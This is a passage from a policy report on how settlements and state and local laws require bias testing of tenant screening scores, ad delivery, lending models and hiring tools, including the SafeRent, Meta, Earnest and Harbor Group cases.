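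Competition is a reason to protect a model's exact weights and code, which a rival could copy, but it does not justify hiding the list of inputs, the outcome the model predicts, or pass rates by race at common minimum scores. None of these would let a rival rebuild the model.

Privacy is a good reason not to publish training data. TechEquity wants companies to give anonymized data to regulators and researchers. But removing names may not be enough, because eviction cases are public and a filing date and county could identify a tenant. That risk is a reason to control who handles the data, but it doesn't apply to a reviewer who works on the vendor's own computers.

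Confidential review by a third party would meet most of these objections. The reviewer would sign an agreement not to disclose the formula, test it on real applicants and publish the results. The Upstart monitorship shows that this can work. It also shows the main weakness of such a review, since Upstart was free to reject the monitor's standard.

Another risk is that a vendor will hire whichever reviewer is easiest to please. Accountants call this opinion shopping, and *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) cites research on it in financial auditing. A regulator or court could reduce the risk by choosing the reviewer and having the vendor pay. The reviewer should also get the minimum scores that the vendor's customers use, and publish the pass rate at each common minimum with the number of applicants it is based on.

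## What testing do settlements and state laws now require?

The clearest duties to test housing software come from settlements, and each settlement binds only the company that signed it. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that would have required impact assessments of software used in housing decisions, but repealed it in May 2026, before it took effect. New York City requires annual bias audits, but only of hiring software, and state auditors found that the city enforced the requirement poorly.

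### The SafeRent settlement

On November 20, 2024, Judge Kelley approved a settlement between SafeRent and the voucher holders who had sued over its screening score. Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024), SafeRent pays up to $2.275 million. That includes $1.175 million for a fund that covers payments to rejected applicants, administrative costs and awards to the two lead plaintiffs. The court awarded the plaintiffs' lawyers the other $1.1 million, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC*. Only voucher holders who lost an apartment in Massachusetts because of their score can collect.

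SafeRent also agreed to change its products for five years, starting when it certifies that it has made the changes. It had to do so within a year of signing, so the terms should expire by about March 2030.

The changes differ among SafeRent's three scoring models. Many landlords use the "affordable" model for applicants with vouchers, and SafeRent can no longer give those landlords a score or a recommendation based on one. A landlord who uses the "market" or "no-credit" model must certify that the applicant does not have a voucher, or SafeRent will withhold the score. Landlords who don't get a score still receive the applicant's underlying records. SafeRent must also train landlords on how the models differ.

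These product changes apply to SafeRent's customers generally, not just those in Massachusetts. A press article reposted by Cohen Milstein, one of the firms that represented the plaintiffs, describes the bar on scores for voucher holders as nationwide.

SafeRent can bring back a score for voucher holders if the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), or another organization both sides accept, finds the score valid for them. This condition applies only during the agreement's five-year period. Greater Boston Legal Services (2024), which helped represent the plaintiffs, instead described it as a condition on any new score SafeRent wants to use after that period.

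### What the agreement leaves open

The agreement does not define "valid". A score is usually called valid if it predicts what it is supposed to predict, which matters at the second step of the burden-shifting test. According to Cohen Milstein's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Support of Their Unopposed Motion* (2024), the plaintiffs alleged that the score relied heavily on debts unrelated to renting and that such debts do not predict whether someone will pay the rent. But a score could predict missed rent among voucher holders and still reject far more Black than white voucher holders. Testing for disparate impact also means comparing pass rates by race, which the agreement does not require.

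Even the narrower test needs a lot of data. Suppose 10 percent of voucher tenants with high scores and 15 percent of those with low scores fall behind on their share of the rent. The validator would need about 690 tenants in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

The settlement may make that data easier to collect. SafeRent has to keep the score out of its reports, but the product terms don't stop it from calculating one privately. It could compare these hidden scores with how the tenancies turned out, including those of low scorers whom a landlord would have rejected after seeing the score. This would reduce but not eliminate the selective labels problem, because landlords would still see applicants' debts and court records.

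The agreement also has two gaps that validation does not close. SafeRent may still give landlords a general credit score, such as a FICO score, as long as it names the source. A landlord can therefore reject a voucher holder for a low FICO score, although HUD knew of no study showing that such scores predict a successful tenancy. And SafeRent does not have to check a landlord's certification, so a leasing agent who ticks the box out of habit will receive a score for a voucher holder.

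The settlement did not decide any legal question, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Final Approval Order* (2024) bars anyone from using it as evidence that SafeRent did anything wrong. In ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement*, SafeRent said it still believes its scores comply with the law and called litigation "time-consuming and expensive". The parties reached their deal before formal discovery, after SafeRent had given the plaintiffs' lawyers confidential documents on how its models worked. The public therefore still doesn't know whether the score would have failed a disparate impact test.

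### Harbor Group and PERQ

The Illinois case against the property manager Harbor Group concerned the stage before screening. Elizabeth Richardson, who had a voucher, alleged that Harbor Group used an automated leasing agent to reject her and other voucher holders who applied online. The Daily Northwestern's *Illinois housing management companies to settle with Open Communities* (2024) reports that an investigation by the fair housing group Open Communities found that the software, made by PERQ, told renters that no vouchers were accepted.

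Under the settlement, the defendants agreed not to deny applicants solely because of their source of income. Open Communities said it would monitor them for two years, review their policies with them and train Harbor Group's employees nationwide. PERQ promised not to supply bots that automatically deny housing to voucher applicants in violation of the Fair Housing Act, according to Evanston Now's *Fair housing group wins voucher discrimination settlement*. Open Communities would also help write the bots' replies to questions about vouchers. The defendants admitted no wrongdoing, and the parties kept the payment confidential.

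This standard is an absolute prohibition, so a single refusal from the bot is enough to show a problem. The reviewer was the plaintiff, which had a strong incentive to look for violations, but the announced terms do not include publishing its findings.

### Meta's numerical targets

The Justice Department's 2022 settlement with Meta, Facebook's owner, set numerical targets. The department alleged that Meta's software skewed the audience for housing ads by race and sex relative to the people advertisers had chosen to reach. Meta paid $115,054, then the maximum civil penalty under the Fair Housing Act, and agreed to build a system that adjusts the audience while an ad runs, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms*.

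The parties measure the skew as "variance":

variance = ½ × Σ |group's share of the eligible audience − group's share of actual views|

Each group's share of the eligible audience is weighted by how many advertisements of any kind its members usually see. If men and women each make up half of the eligible audience but men receive 40 percent of the views, the variance is half the sum of the two 10-point gaps, or 10 percent. Meta has to keep a set proportion of its advertisements, but not all of them, below a limit.

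The consulting firm Guidehouse checks the results every four months. The figures below, for advertisements with more than 1,000 views, come from its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), which covers May to August 2024.

| Variance | Share of advertisements required | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|
| By sex, 10 percent or less | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| By sex, 5 percent or less | 84.5% | 89.0% |
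| By estimated race, 10 percent or less | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| By estimated race, 5 percent or less | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target, and Guidehouse's calculations matched Meta's exactly. The match is weak evidence because Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta supplied. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* that the reviewer cannot look inside Meta's systems and does not run test advertisements. Meta also proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer and pays it, although the Justice Department had to consent to the choice.

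Guidehouse tested Meta's method on artificial data and found the results sensitive to Meta's 50 percent probability threshold for assigning a user to a racial group from BISG estimates. Guidehouse considered the threshold reasonable, but assigning each person to one group biases measured gaps in audits of pass rates.

Imana and colleagues tested the system independently by running 36 pairs of identical advertisements, with the system on for only one advertisement in each pair. In the 18 pairs used to measure variance by race, the variance exceeded 10 percent whenever the system was off, but turning it on brought the variance below 10 percent in all 18 pairs and below 5 percent in 15. The system therefore seems to do what the settlement requires, although the researchers could not see Meta's eligible audience and estimated it from the advertisements that had run with the system on.

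But the advertisements also reached 9.8 percent fewer people on average, and advertisers paid 12 percent more per person reached. In four of six tests of a hair product advertisement that tends to reach Black women, both groups being compared saw the advertisement less once the system was on.

Imana and colleagues trace the problem to the settlement's metric, which counts views rather than people. Showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would therefore count as perfectly balanced. The metric also gives every ad equal weight, however many views it receives. In a sample of political ads, the largest 19 percent accounted for 79 percent of all views, so Meta could leave most views uncorrected and still meet its target for race. The researchers did not show that Meta had done this.

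A settlement over a screening score could have the same weakness. If the landlord in the 1,000-applicant example had to raise her adverse impact ratio from 0.75 to 0.80, she could do it by rejecting 30 more white applicants without accepting any more Black applicants. To prevent this, the settlement would have to forbid her from accepting fewer people overall.

The court's oversight of Meta was due to end on June 27, 2026, according to the Justice Department. The department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists five Guidehouse reports, the latest covering the period ending in August 2024.

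Meta has also voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements. When Imana and colleagues labeled the hair product advertisement as a job or credit advertisement, variance by race stayed above 10 percent, about as high as with no correction. That suggests the binding targets made a difference.

### Earnest's annual tests

Massachusetts settled with the student lender Earnest for $2.5 million in July 2025. The state alleged that Earnest had never tested its lending models for disparate impact. One model had used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, which penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Earnest denied the allegations.

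The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* requires Earnest, a student loan company, to test its models every year, and again after a trigger such as a model update or a credible employee complaint. An internal team runs the tests. If a model does not comply with the law, Earnest must retrain or otherwise change it. The testing clauses set no numerical standard or end date, and they do not require Earnest to publish the results. Earnest must, however, report regularly on its compliance, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Massachusetts AG Reaches Settlement with Student Loan Company Earnest Operations LLC* (2025).

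The terms most useful to an auditor require Earnest to keep each application's inputs, the model's prediction, the decision, and the borrower's later payment history. A screening company with the same records for tenants could measure pass rates, check whether its score predicts missed rent, and compare alternative models. Most screening companies would have to get the payment history from landlords.

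### Colorado and other state and local rules

On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaces Colorado's 2024 AI Act, a law that would have applied to "high-risk" AI systems. The new law covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people, including housing decisions (Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026)). It drops the earlier act's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026)) and its requirement for impact assessments (Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026)).

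The new law gives applicants individual rights instead. Particle's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules*, a news aggregator's summary, lists notice before a company uses the tool, a plain-language explanation, correction of errors, and meaningful human review. Companies must also keep records for three years. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) quotes a definition of "adverse outcome" that includes materially worse terms as well as lost access. Being accepted only with a much larger deposit might therefore count as an adverse outcome.

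The right to human review could have helped Mary Louis. When she offered references from two landlords, the management company replied that it "cannot override the outcome" of the screening. But none of these rights would reveal a gap in pass rates between groups, because each applicant learns only about her own case.

Colorado's law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Skadden notes that this depends on the state's attorney general finishing the required rules by then. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) reports that a pending lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay the law. The Trump administration has also tried to block state AI laws.

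Other state and local rules, such as Philadelphia's on credit scores and New Jersey's on criminal records, mostly control which facts a landlord may use. An auditor can check compliance with these rules by reading the filter's settings, without comparing results across groups. State disparate impact law also gives landlords a reason to test.

A settlement can require a property manager to test its compliance with local tenant screening rules. Washington, D.C., protects voucher holders and people with past evictions or criminal records in tenant screening. To settle a case there, the property manager AIR agreed to ask about vouchers before checking income or credit, list all its criteria on its website, and test its own compliance, according to the Washington Lawyers' Committee's *D.C. Civil Rights Group Settles Tenant Screening Discrimination Case*.

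### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers across the city who use automated hiring or promotion tools to get an independent bias audit every year, post it publicly and notify candidates about the tool, or face civil penalties (DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). Under the city's rules, the audit must calculate the selection rate for each racial group and sex and the ratio between those rates, much like an adverse impact ratio.

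In December 2025 New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published a review of the law's first two years of enforcement. He called enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance checks, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). His auditors found 17 instances of possible noncompliance among 32 companies, whereas the city had found one (RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance website's summary). The sample is too small to estimate how many employers comply, but the city missed most of the possible violations that the auditors found.

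Part of the reason is that the city relied on employers' own disclosures. According to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city had trouble spotting violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. A regulator cannot tell from an employer's website whether a missing audit means that the employer broke the law, uses no such tool, or has decided that its tool falls outside the legal definition.

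Tenant screening would be harder to police this way, because few renters know which company screened them and screening companies do not have to register with the federal government. A city that wanted screening scores audited would do better to require audits from the companies that sell the scores, and to require landlords to name the company they use.

### How the arrangements compare

| | Who checks | Standard | Are results public? | After a bad result |
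|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRent | NFHA or another agreed body | "Valid" for voucher holders, undefined | No duty to publish | The score stays off reports |
| Harbor Group and PERQ | Open Communities, the plaintiff | No automatic refusal of vouchers | No duty announced | Open Communities can return to court |
| Meta | Guidehouse, which Meta pays | Variance in who sees an advertisement | Yes, five reports | A court supervises |
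| Earnest | Earnest's own team | Compliance with the law, no number | No duty in the testing clauses | Earnest must change the model |
| New York City | Independent auditor | Selection rates by group | Yes, the employer posts them | No duty to stop using the tool |

The SafeRent agreement has the best default because SafeRent loses sales if nobody validates its score. In New York, by contrast, posting a bad audit exposes an employer to a lawsuit, while posting nothing has so far carried little risk.

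The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) is also the most independent of the outside reviewers, since SafeRent did not choose it alone. A screening company might object that NFHA is an advocate as well as a reviewer. NFHA filed a complaint against the rental platform Tenant Turner and in July 2026 announced an agreement with the company, which still denies that its platform discriminated. The SafeRent agreement partly addresses this concern by allowing another organization to serve as reviewer if both sides accept it.

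None of these standards covers all three steps of the disparate impact test. Meta's variance and New York's selection rates measure disparity, the first step. SafeRent's validation addresses justification, the second. Earnest's duty to comply with the law could also cover the third, the search for a less discriminatory model, but the company decides how to test for it. Relman Colfax's monitorship of Upstart covered more of the test than any of these, but it ended without agreement on how much accuracy a fairer model could acceptably lose.

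### Industry objections

Colorado's 2024 act drew criticism for its broad scope, the burden on businesses and uncertainty about how to comply, according to Byte Back (2026). The objection about burden is strong for small landlords, who have too few applicants to audit and no access to the vendor's model. It is weaker for vendors, who can spread the cost of an audit over many customers. For example, a $250,000 audit would cost 50 cents per report for a company that sells 500,000 reports a year at $25 to $35 each.

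A company might also object that an audit creates evidence for plaintiffs. If a landlord learns that her minimum score produces a ratio of 0.75 and keeps that minimum, a rejected applicant could use the audit to prove the disparity. The landlord could commission the audit through her lawyer, which may keep the results confidential, but then renters and regulators would not see them.

This fear is reasonable, but avoiding audits gives limited protection. A landlord can be liable for a disparate impact she did not know about, and a plaintiff who reaches discovery can have an expert do the same analysis. Failing to test can also count against a company. Massachusetts alleged that Earnest's failure to test was itself an unfair business practice under the state's consumer protection law.

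That theory may not extend to screening companies. No court ruled on it in Earnest's case, and Judge Kelley dismissed the SafeRent plaintiffs' claims under the same law because she found that SafeRent's conduct was not "trade or commerce" as the statute defines it. A legislature that wants screening companies to test their scores would therefore have to require it directly. It could also limit how plaintiffs use a published audit, which would weaken the objection but make some valid claims harder to prove.
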